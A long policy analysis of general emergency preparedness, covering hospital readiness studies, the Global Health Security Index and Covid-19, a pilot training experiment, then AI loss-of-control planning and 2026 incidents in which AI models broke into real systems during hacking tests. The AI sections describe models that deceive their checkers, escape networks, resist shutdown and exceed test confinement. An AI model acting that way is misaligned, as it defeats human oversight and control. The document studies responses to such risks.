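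Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against catching Covid-19 faded within months and fell further as new variants appeared, although protection against severe illness lasted longer. A vaccine that worked against a whole family of viruses would also be better than a fast one, because doctors could use it on the first day of an outbreak. But nobody can have such a vaccine ready for a virus from a family that scientists have barely studied, which is when a quick first vaccine is most useful. Kennedy's objection was about how well mRNA vaccines work against diseases that are already common, not how soon the country could have one against a new disease.

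The government's plans for 2026 still favour general tools. ASPR prioritises technologies that work against many threats, including new vaccine platforms, and NIH is funding research on representatives of nine virus families. NIH is also backing an influenza vaccine made from whole virus, which it hopes will protect against many strains, and planned a second round of trials for early 2026. If the vaccine works, it could save months in an influenza pandemic, but it would not protect against a coronavirus.

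The agency's development arm says its current funding does not cover late-stage work or purchases for most emerging diseases. ASPR estimates that developing products against its priority virus families will cost $1.42 billion over the five years to 2029, excluding influenza and a few others that it budgets for separately. Its estimate for anthrax alone is $1.40 billion.

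## Statistical and experimental tests of general preparedness

Each of the wars, disasters and epidemics described so far has more than one possible explanation, and nobody can rerun them with different preparations. Quarantelli concluded from his field research that preparing for disasters and managing them well were only partly correlated, but he gave no figure. Other researchers have tried to measure the relationship by comparing hospitals and countries and, in one experiment, by training two groups of pilots differently.

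### Readiness in Israeli hospitals

*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* describes Israel's all-hazards policy for hospitals and tests whether a hospital that is ready for one kind of emergency is also ready for others. The study rated 24 general hospitals on their readiness for mass casualties (such as those from a bombing), mass poisonings and biological events.

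They used a list of 490 items, which 229 experts had helped to choose and rank by importance. Of the items, 239 applied to every emergency, 67 only to mass casualties, 78 only to poisonings and 106 only to biological events. One item was whether the emergency department had at least 15 protective masks to hand, and another was whether more than 85 per cent of its nurses had scored above 90 in a toxicology test. Sixteen assessors read each hospital's written procedures and then visited. Overall scores ranged from 32 to 100.

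Hospitals that ranked high for one emergency tended to rank fairly high for the others. The correlation was 0.55 between mass casualties and poisonings, 0.54 between mass casualties and biological events, and 0.46 between poisonings and biological events, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. These correlations are moderate, and with only 24 hospitals, the figure of 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

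The researchers also correlated each component of preparedness with the total score for each emergency. The table gives the correlations for training and equipment, with a dash where the result could easily be due to chance.

| Component | Total for mass casualties | Total for poisonings | Total for biological events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for mass casualties | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Training for poisonings | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
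| Training for biological events | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Equipment for mass casualties | – | – | – |
| Equipment for poisonings | – | 0.75 | – |
| Equipment for biological events | 0.51 | – | 0.59 |

Training for poisonings is part of the total for poisonings, so their correlation of 0.84 is not very informative. The correlations between one emergency and another are more useful. All six of these were significant for training, but only one was for equipment. This makes sense because a drill for any emergency gives staff practice in calling in colleagues and dividing up the work, whereas a decontamination shower is not much use in an epidemic.

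The results for written procedures are harder to interpret. Procedures for biological events correlated with readiness for all three emergencies, but procedures for mass casualties did not correlate even with readiness for mass casualties. The researchers suggest that experienced staff rely less on written instructions in a familiar emergency. That may be true, but the assessors completed a checklist and did not watch staff treat casualties. Perhaps most hospitals had similar procedures for mass casualties, which would leave little variation to correlate with readiness.

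### Shared items and better-run hospitals

The 239 common items could have produced the correlations between emergencies by themselves. If they counted towards all three totals, they made up 78 per cent of the items for mass casualties (239 of 306) and 75 per cent of those for poisonings (239 of 317). Suppose that all items varied equally and independently, so that a hospital good at one thing was no more likely to be good at anything else. The two totals would still correlate, simply because they overlap:

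239 ÷ √(306 × 317) = 0.77

The reported figure was lower, at 0.55. Either the common items varied less between hospitals than the other items, or the assessors scored them separately for each emergency. The researchers do not explain how they counted the common items in the three totals. A better check would be to correlate only the scores on the 67, 78 and 106 items that were specific to one emergency.

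Good management could also explain the results. A capable director may hold drills for bombings, buy enough masks and keep the epidemic plan up to date, without any of these improving the others. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and give strong leadership as an example. To rule it out, they would have had to follow hospitals over time and see whether those that added drills for mass casualties also became better prepared for poisonings.

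Every hospital in the study worked under the same all-hazards policy, so the study could not compare them with hospitals that planned for one threat at a time. The lead researcher worked for the ministry that set the policy, and ministry staff were among the assessors. Pairs of assessors agreed on at least 95 per cent of their ratings, but the checklist could still have measured the wrong things.

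The study's most important limitation is that it measured readiness rather than performance, so it does not show whether high-scoring hospitals saved more patients. It nonetheless recommends that governments discourage hospitals from writing a separate plan for each emergency. Its evidence supports the milder advice that hospitals should put effort into training, which seems more likely than equipment to be useful in several kinds of emergency.

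### The Global Health Security Index before and after Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed researchers to compare countries' preparedness with their results. In October 2019, the Economist Intelligence Unit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a research centre at Johns Hopkins University had published the Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. According to *Health system resilience and pandemic response*, the United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Singapore was 24th and China 51st.

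The Index covers only disease, so it cannot test all-hazards planning as a whole. But most of its items, such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospital capacity, are useful against many diseases, and the choice of items predates the discovery of Covid-19.

Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index tended to have slightly more deaths per million. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.31 for the first half of 2020. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation later reversed in Britain and the major countries of the European Union. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

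Early studies also compared countries whose death counts varied widely in completeness. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that official figures up to the end of 2021 included about 75 per cent of Covid-19 deaths in high-income countries but only 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. A well-prepared country has more laboratories and better records, so it counts more of its deaths. It also tends to be richer and to have more old people, who were far more likely to die if infected.

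The same researchers compared countries over the first 300 days of their epidemics, allowing for income. A 10 per cent higher score was associated with 9 per cent more reported deaths. After they corrected for under-reporting, it was associated with 1 per cent fewer deaths, and after they also corrected for age, with 10 per cent fewer. Even the last result was only borderline statistically significant. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, had already reached a similar explanation by other methods, and added that epidemics began earlier in high-scoring countries.

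Age may matter less in comparisons between similar countries. Madden (2026) found in *Covid-19 related excess mortality* that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of a selection of countries. The adjustment probably matters most when a study compares Europe with countries that have much younger populations, as worldwide studies of the Index do.

### How the result depends on estimates of deaths

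*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) provides the most favourable evidence for the Index. The study covered 183 countries and used excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be normal without a pandemic, which avoids the problem of undiagnosed cases. To adjust for age, it divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there at the American Covid-19 death rate for every age. If a country had 30,000 excess deaths and American rates would have produced 20,000, its ratio was 1.5.

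The correlation between the Index and excess mortality was a weak 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower age-adjusted excess mortality. After accounting for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The worldwide average ratio was 1.79.

These figures used estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). Many countries do not register all deaths, so statisticians have to model them, and the results vary by model. When the researchers used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist instead, the link between the Index and excess deaths disappeared. They note that those two sets rely more on reported Covid-19 deaths, which could hide a real benefit. But the IHME model could also have created a false one, and the comparison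 does not show which set is right.

According to the GHS Index website, staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the Index, co-wrote the study. They had an interest in a favourable result, but they published the unfavourable check. They also published a correlation for each part of the Index, where a negative figure means that higher scores went with fewer deaths.

| Part of the Index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
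|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 |
| Whole Index | −0.39 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The parts closest to an emergency manager's daily work had the weakest associations, and the last two could easily be due to chance. This is poor evidence that exercises are useless, because the Index relies on publicly available information, which can show that a country held an exercise but not whether officials acted on the findings. Britain, for example, largely failed to act on the findings of Exercise Cygnus.

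### Trust and national wealth

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either how many people caught the virus or how many of those infected died, up to September 2021. They first adjusted for factors that governments mostly could not change during the pandemic, such as age, income, altitude and population density. They then tested 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health care and ten of politics and society.

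Trust stood out, with fewer infections in countries where more people said they trusted their government or most other people. The researchers calculated that the world might have had 13 per cent fewer infections if trust in government had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark, and 40 per cent fewer if trust in other people had been. Both figures assume that trust caused the difference. Trust in other people is closely tied to lower inequality and less corruption, which may explain part of the 40 per cent. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

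The Lancet study and the 2023 study of 183 countries both used IHME's estimates, so different death counts cannot be the main reason they disagree about the Index. They measured different outcomes, and the Lancet study adjusted for many more national characteristics. Whether it should have done so depends on how those characteristics affect deaths. Adjusting for income, for example, removes some of the benefit of preparedness if money mainly buys laboratories and nurses. But if rich countries have fewer deaths for other reasons, not adjusting for income would overstate that benefit.

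Newer studies have not settled this. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed 59 countries and found that higher Index scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The association weakened within advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer significant in either group. Advanced economies had a higher average score than emerging ones (58 against 47) and lower excess mortality, so the two measures would be correlated across all 59 countries even if the score made no difference within either group. However, each group was small and had a narrower range of scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

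*The Global Health Security Index*, a research summary that Boyd, Baker and Wilson published in December 2025, separates island countries from the rest. Higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths among non-island countries, even after the researchers adjusted for income and corruption. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. Among islands, the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. The researchers attribute this difference largely to border controls, which they think the Index gives too little attention. Countries that kept the virus out had less need for the hospitals and laboratories that raise a country's score.

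### Keeping childhood vaccinations going

In *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025) avoided the problem of counting Covid-19 deaths by examining whether countries kept vaccinating children during the pandemic. This is closer to a test of general capacity because it shows whether a health service could cope with a shock and still do its ordinary work.

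The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. In 169 countries scoring below 57 on the Index, average coverage fell from 86.3 per cent before the pandemic to about 83 per cent in 2020–22. In the 22 countries scoring 57 or more, it fell from 92.9 to about 92.5 per cent. The fall was therefore nearly three percentage points larger in the lower-scoring countries, or 0.9 points larger after the researchers allowed for region and income.

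Following the same countries over time is an improvement, because a well-run country's higher starting level cannot by itself produce the result. But the researchers arrived at the figure of 57 by trying successive cut-offs until they found the lowest that showed a benefit, which makes a chance result more likely. Nineteen of the 22 high-scoring countries were rich, and none was in either of the two poorest income groups. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether preparedness would protect vaccination in a poor country.

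The later studies give good reason to dismiss the early finding that preparedness made things worse. The evidence that it helped is weaker because it depends on which estimates of deaths researchers use and how they account for national wealth. Government effectiveness and trust have the strongest links to outcomes, and may help a country in the way a good director helps a hospital.

### Varied training for pilots

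An experiment can separate the effect of preparation from that of good management, because researchers decide who gets which preparation. In a study published in 2018, researchers in the Netherlands used a flight simulator to test whether unpredictable practice would help 20 airline pilots with a problem they had not practised.

The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them no longer flew. Both groups of ten practised handling engine and rudder failures in 14 short runs over about half an hour. Pilots in the control group knew what would fail and repeated the same runs. Pilots in the other group knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers varied the order and timing of the failures and the side of the aircraft they affected. This group took longer to identify faults during practice.

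The next test used a new combination of faults. During take-off the right engine lost much of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. An aircraft with one strong engine tends to turn and roll towards the weaker one. The pilot can resist this with the control surfaces, but below about 80 knots the airflow over them is too slow for them to work well. At such speeds, adding power from the good engine makes the roll worse. A pilot who understood this would land faster than usual or use very little power.

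Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four control pilots lost control so badly that the researchers stopped the run. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, the control group was using an average of 56 per cent of the good engine's power, and the group with varied training was using 19 per cent. Pilots with varied training also said the faults were less surprising and easier to understand.

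The researchers also gave the same pilots an unrelated problem, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to show too low a speed. Varied training made no clear difference to how quickly they identified the fault. Pilots with varied training took an average of 118 seconds, against 136 seconds for the control group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it found nothing close to the difference in landings.

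The two results suggest that varied practice helps people apply learned principles to new situations, but offer no good evidence that it makes them better at handling surprises in general. A city that practised floods of different sizes, at different hours and with different roads closed might cope better with a flood unlike any it had rehearsed, but those drills probably wouldn't help much if a computer failure cut off its water.

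The experiment also tested the pilots soon after they practised, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. The researchers made the training both more varied and less predictable, and cannot say which change mattered more. They moved three experienced pilots into the control group to balance the groups, but this would be more likely to hide a benefit than to create one. A bigger difficulty in applying the result to emergency management is that pilots fly the aircraft themselves, whereas an emergency manager depends on dozens of organisations. Better training might not have helped a New York fire chief whose radio messages did not get through.

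### What a better test would measure

A good test of all-hazards planning would compare organisations that planned around common tasks with organisations that spent the same amount on separate plans for each threat. Researchers could assign hospitals or counties to the two approaches at random. If officials refused to leave any of them with the approach they considered worse, all could eventually adopt the common plan, in random order.

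The researchers would then run unannounced drills. Some should use emergencies both groups had planned for, since separate plans might work better there and planners need to know how much they would lose by giving them up. Others should be larger than the plans assumed, come when staff were already busy, or involve a hazard that no plan covered. Observers who did not know which approach an organisation had taken could record how long it took to warn people, how many messages reached the right person, how many patients staff treated correctly in the first hours, and when someone with the authority to make a decision made it.

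Such a trial would need about 64 hospitals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate difference between the groups (half a standard deviation). Israel has too few hospitals, but a larger country could run the trial, and holding several drills at each hospital would reduce the number of hospitals needed.

Drills measure performance better than a checklist does, but they are not real emergencies. Practice can even do harm if it teaches the wrong lesson. *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* describes how five hours in a poor simulator could leave a trainee needing ten extra hours in the air. The researchers should therefore keep records on both groups for years and compare how they handle real floods, fires and epidemics. They should also repeat the drills after a year or so, because staff who seldom deal with emergencies forget their training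 fairly quickly, and the Israeli study could not show how often hospitals need to practise.

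## Plans for AI emergencies

People planning for an AI catastrophe have no earlier one to study, unlike hospitals preparing for a bombing or an epidemic, so they work from invented scenarios and smaller incidents, such as those of 2026. Most of their plans deal with *loss of control*, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Some also cover attackers who use AI.

### Three scenarios from 2024

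*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, examined whether the American federal government could detect and respond to three threats. In the first, a company loses control of a powerful AI model. In the second, a foreign government steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. In the third, users get round the safeguards on a public model and use it to develop biological weapons.

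The loss-of-control scenario begins with a model that speeds up a company's research tenfold. The company fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead, so it lets the model do much of the research itself. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to deceive the scientists who check it and break out of the company's network. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which officials to tell.

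Several of the ten recommendations address details like these. Wasil and colleagues wanted a government hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with employees of AI companies, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations. They also proposed a federal AI emergency unit, better protection for model weights, and a written plan for each scenario, with triggers for activating it. They noted that the National Preparedness Report, an official account of how ready the country is for disasters, did not cover AI.

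Wasil and colleagues chose their scenarios for plausibility and warned that reality never matches a scenario exactly. They also listed factors that would change the course of events, such as the developer's attitude to safety and how much officials already knew. Davis had asked defence planners to vary their assumptions in much the same way, but Wasil and colleagues developed only one version of the loss-of-control scenario.

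The three threats would need different amounts of new planning. After a biological attack, doctors would need tests, isolation wards and vaccines whether or not the attackers had used AI. If thieves used a stolen model to attack computer networks, cyber-security teams would already know how to do much of the work. A model that was trying to avoid shutdown would be far less familiar to responders.

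### When an incident becomes an emergency

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies did not agree on which abilities make a model dangerous or on the best warning signs, and companies' safety policies differed on when to escalate a problem.

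Early warning depended largely on developers, who tested their models before release and monitored them afterwards, while outsiders did little checking. A model may behave differently in a test, and nobody can reliably monitor one that people have downloaded and modified. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria. They also wanted companies to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns.

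One possible threshold comes from general disaster planning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, sorted loss of control over AI into three degrees. The mildest, "deviation", causes less economic loss than the level at which American officials treat any hazard as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

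A threshold based on losses is easy to understand and lets officials treat AI emergencies like floods or earthquakes. But it measures damage already done, so officials who waited for losses to reach it would act late. They also need a trigger based on warning signs, though such a trigger will produce false alarms.

Suppose a country has 200 serious computer failures a year, and an uncontrolled AI system causes one such failure every ten years. A test that recognises every real case but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will raise about ten false alarms a year, or 100 for each real case. Officials would soon stop trusting the test if they shut down a region's networks after every alarm, but they could tolerate that many false alarms if they began by telephoning the developer and watching more closely.

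### AI in China's emergency system

The Chinese government has added AI to an emergency system it already uses for other hazards. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) interpret AI's inclusion in the list as a sign that Chinese leaders are seriously considering the risk of AI catastrophes.

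A place on a list is not a plan, however. The closest thing to a hazard annex is guidance that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI services. The committee sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also adopted the four phases of China's general emergency law:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
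3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

The guidance covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

To fill this gap, they recommend that regulators require *frontier safety policies*, in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what precautions it would then take. Leading companies elsewhere already publish such policies. In July 2025 two Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, proposed a voluntary version with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

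These thresholds partly fill the gap that Somani and colleagues found, because they specify when a company should take more care or stop developing a model. They don't specify when a government should declare an emergency. Zhang and colleagues place the policies in the first two phases and compare their aim to that of fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Officials would still need a way to respond if prevention failed.

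### Response and resilience

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) concentrates on what to do after prevention has failed. He defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan can help only if recovery is possible. For cases where it would otherwise be impossible, he wants governments to change conditions beforehand, for example by making sure that people can physically shut down energy systems.

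Gruetzemacher divides recoverable incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, many AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to supervise them, as automated traders can in a financial market. He would prepare automatic circuit-breakers that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it and may adapt to what they do. For these incidents, he prefers a series of increasingly drastic steps that officials must authorise.

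For both types, he describes three classes of containment, ranging from isolating a single system to shutting down computing, networks or even power across a wide area. After an adversarial incident, officials could lift the restrictions only once they had made sure that the system could not restart.

The most drastic steps would themselves be disasters, since a long power cut would stop medical equipment and break supply chains. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines, backup power and the ability to keep governing after a shutdown. Leaders who know the country can cope will be more willing to order a shutdown. A government could use the same preparations after a severe storm or an enemy attack, so they are the clearest example of general capacity in these proposals.

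Two of his claims are more doubtful. He says that governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. That is plausible for a switch that stops one company's system, but his middle category includes dividing up a national network, where a false alarm could do a great deal of damage. He also suggests that strong preparations would deter an AI system from trying to take control. They might deter a system that judges its chances accurately, but there is no evidence yet that they would.

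The framework also leaves out detection and verification. Gruetzemacher thinks the response should work even if these go badly, but officials have to choose between circuit-breakers and escalation before they are sure what they are facing. They could reasonably start with measures that suit either choice, such as isolating the affected system.

The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | What it prepares for | AI-specific measures | Measures useful in other emergencies |
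|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Loss of control, stolen weights, biological weapons | Inspectors in AI companies, specialist hotline, scenario plans | Clear division of work between agencies, drills, contacts with other governments |
| Somani and colleagues | Loss of control | Shared definition, better tests, research on containment | Coordination across sectors and countries |
| Stix and colleagues | Loss of control, by degree | Limits on where AI systems work and what they may do | Response plans that officials can put into effect easily |
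| Zhang and colleagues | Loss of control and weapons of mass destruction | Safety policies with capability thresholds | China's existing four-phase system |
| Gruetzemacher | Catastrophic loss of control | Circuit-breakers, escalating containment | Food, medicines, backup power, continuity of government |

Most of the shared measures are organisational and would cost little, but agencies would have to practise them. Food reserves and backup power are far more expensive, and a government would find it hard to justify them by the danger from AI alone.

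### Who receives the reports

In September 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American state law on AI incidents. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in most cases within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents (Governor of California, 2025).

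Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to the rule quoted on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Both kinds of document are exempt from the state's public records law. This may make companies more candid, but it also prevents hospitals and power companies from learning directly from the reports.

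California's Office of Emergency Services is an all-hazards agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. A California Senate budget document lists divisions for logistics, public safety communications and recovery. The agency also oversees the state's cyber-security centre, and Government Code section 11549.65 requires it to analyse threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. It is therefore well placed to deal with the consequences of an AI incident, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to order a developer to shut down a model. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law, but only afterwards, so this wouldn't stop an incident.

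The law's coverage also proved narrow. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI that summer. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, had written a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

New York's law, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state. Illinois has since passed a law that also covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

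In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice gives developers who follow it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious breach of cyber-security.

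The Commission has more authority than California's emergency office. It can ask companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine those that refuse. These are powers for supervising products on a market. They could keep a dangerous model from new customers, but a recall would not by itself stop a system that its developer no longer controlled.

None of these deadlines suits an incident that unfolds in minutes. Regulators can learn a lot from a report that arrives days later, but an emergency service also needs a phone number that someone answers at night. Wasil and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024.

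### The powers that governments are considering

On 18 November 2026 California published proposals to give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also call for wider incident reporting, independent testing, and shutdown procedures that companies would have to develop and have verified (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State officials consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The shutdown power is only a recommendation until the legislature acts. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

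A day after California published its proposals, three members of Congress released an outline of a federal SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objects that neither proposal specifies what evidence would justify using the power. Somani and colleagues had noted much the same gap 16 months earlier. The commentary adds that a shutdown order is of little use unless someone has tested the procedure and learned what else it will stop.

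A broad power has some merit, because a law that listed exact triggers in 2026 might not cover what a model did in 2028, and officials need room to respond to new kinds of emergency. But broad powers can go unused, as the federal catastrophe annex did during Hurricane Katrina, and the marines who asked for mine-resistant vehicles in 2005 had no guarantee of a prompt decision. A law could leave the final decision to officials but list warning signs that require them to make it within a few hours.

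The federal government has so far done more on information sharing than on emergency powers. In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange information on cyber-security weaknesses (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Members could use those contacts in an emergency, but sharing information does not determine who gives orders.

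Britain's AI minister told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that officials were "developing our plans" for responding when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) cause serious harm. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, says that the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's AI Security Institute are involved. Ministers are considering how a bill before the House of Lords could help organisations identify and report near misses. No government appears to have published a finished national plan for AI emergencies in 2026.

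### Crisis exercises

Officials and researchers have rehearsed several AI crises since 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian networks, held what Axios describes as the first federal exercise on an AI attack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The US Army later ran a wargame (Breaking Defense, 2026). RAND has published accounts of its own series of exercises (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025) and of three exercises in Europe (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, describes another exercise in *Responding to the Unknown*.

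| Exercise | Participants | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | Federal officials and companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia | A cyberattack on a system that uses AI |
| RAND's "Robot Insurgency", published October 2025 | Players acting as the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, in four runs | A national security crisis involving advanced AI |
| US Army, May 2026 | Executives from 14 technology companies, and US Cyber Command | A crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027, with AI-driven attacks on military networks |
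| RAND Europe and partners, published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, acting as cabinet members | A simulated crisis in which AI plays a part |
| Institute for Security and Technology | People from industry, universities and research institutes, among others | Unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company |

People who took part in the 2024 exercise told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. In the Army's scenario, an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. The scenario raised the question of whether commanders should accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime, for example by letting automated defences act without approval. It would be better to settle that before a war, because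 automated defences can cut off healthy systems by mistake.

Another exercise in RAND's series, "Viral Uplift", produced proposals that would be useful well beyond AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Biological surveillance would also help against a natural epidemic, while monitoring the spread of dangerous technology is closer to a threat-specific measure.

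The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario may be the most realistic about the first hours of an emergency. Participants started with ambiguous intelligence, then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. They did not know whether the problem was loss of control, so they could not simply look up the plan for it.

These exercises gave the main roles to national officials and technology companies. That makes sense for testing who would decide on a shutdown, but hospitals and power companies would have to deal with the effects and should help plan for them, as local officials did in the Hurricane Pam exercise. A cabinet discussion also can't show whether a shutdown would work technically. Engineers would need to run a live test on a real system to find that out.

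### Separate plans or additions to existing ones

Speed is a strong reason to write plans specifically for AI. In the press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the UK Cabinet Office warns that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments normally prepare for. An emergency manager who first has to find an AI specialist, and then a lawyer, may lose critical hours. Somani and colleagues write that firewalls and similar defences are essential but may not be enough.

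A hostile AI system would also differ from a flood or a fire because it could respond to the people fighting it. Emergency managers have some experience with intelligent opponents who adapt, such as terrorists, but they can usually assume that terrorists don't influence the computers used to coordinate the response.

One argument for extending existing emergency systems to cover AI is that officials may not know for days whether AI caused a crisis. A power grid failure looks much the same at first whether the cause is a software fault, a foreign government or an AI system, and patients need generators in all three cases. An AI-specific plan would come into use too late if the response began only after experts had agreed that AI was responsible.

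Existing organisations also get practice. California's emergency office deals with real disasters, so its staff know how to bring in supplies and talk to counties. A separate AI unit might wait years for its first serious emergency, and its members would forget their training. But a general agency may not understand a technical warning from an AI company, or may give it low priority during the fire season. Placing a few AI specialists in the existing agency would solve much of this problem, if they could reach someone with the power to act.

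The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because nobody seriously proposes building a second set of hospitals for AI emergencies, and a general plan alone would not be enough to contain a model. The harder problem is that an AI emergency could interfere with tasks common to all emergencies, as Covid-19 did with evacuation centres. Emergency managers normally restore power and communications as fast as they can, but after an adversarial loss of control, Gruetzemacher would have them wait until the threat was gone. Shutting down networks to contain a model would also cut the links emergency managers use to coordinate. An AI annex could include criteria for delaying reconnection, but the communications and power annexes would also have to change so that hospitals and emergency services could keep working while the networks were off.

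## The AI security incidents and technology outages of 2026

Two sets of events in 2026 partly tested how ready companies and governments were for an AI emergency. In the first, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests that should have confined them to imaginary ones. In the second, seven large organisations had computer failures within a week in November, and many people wondered whether AI was to blame.

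Neither the intrusions nor the November failures were catastrophic. The known damage from the intrusions was limited, and staff could still shut the models down. The intrusions would count at most as "deviation", the mildest degree of loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. The best-known November failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States for only about five hours.

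### How the intrusions came to light

To check whether a new model could help hackers, AI companies give it an exercise called capture the flag, in which it has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. They switch off some of the model's safeguards to find out the most it could do. This is safe only if the model cannot harm real computers.

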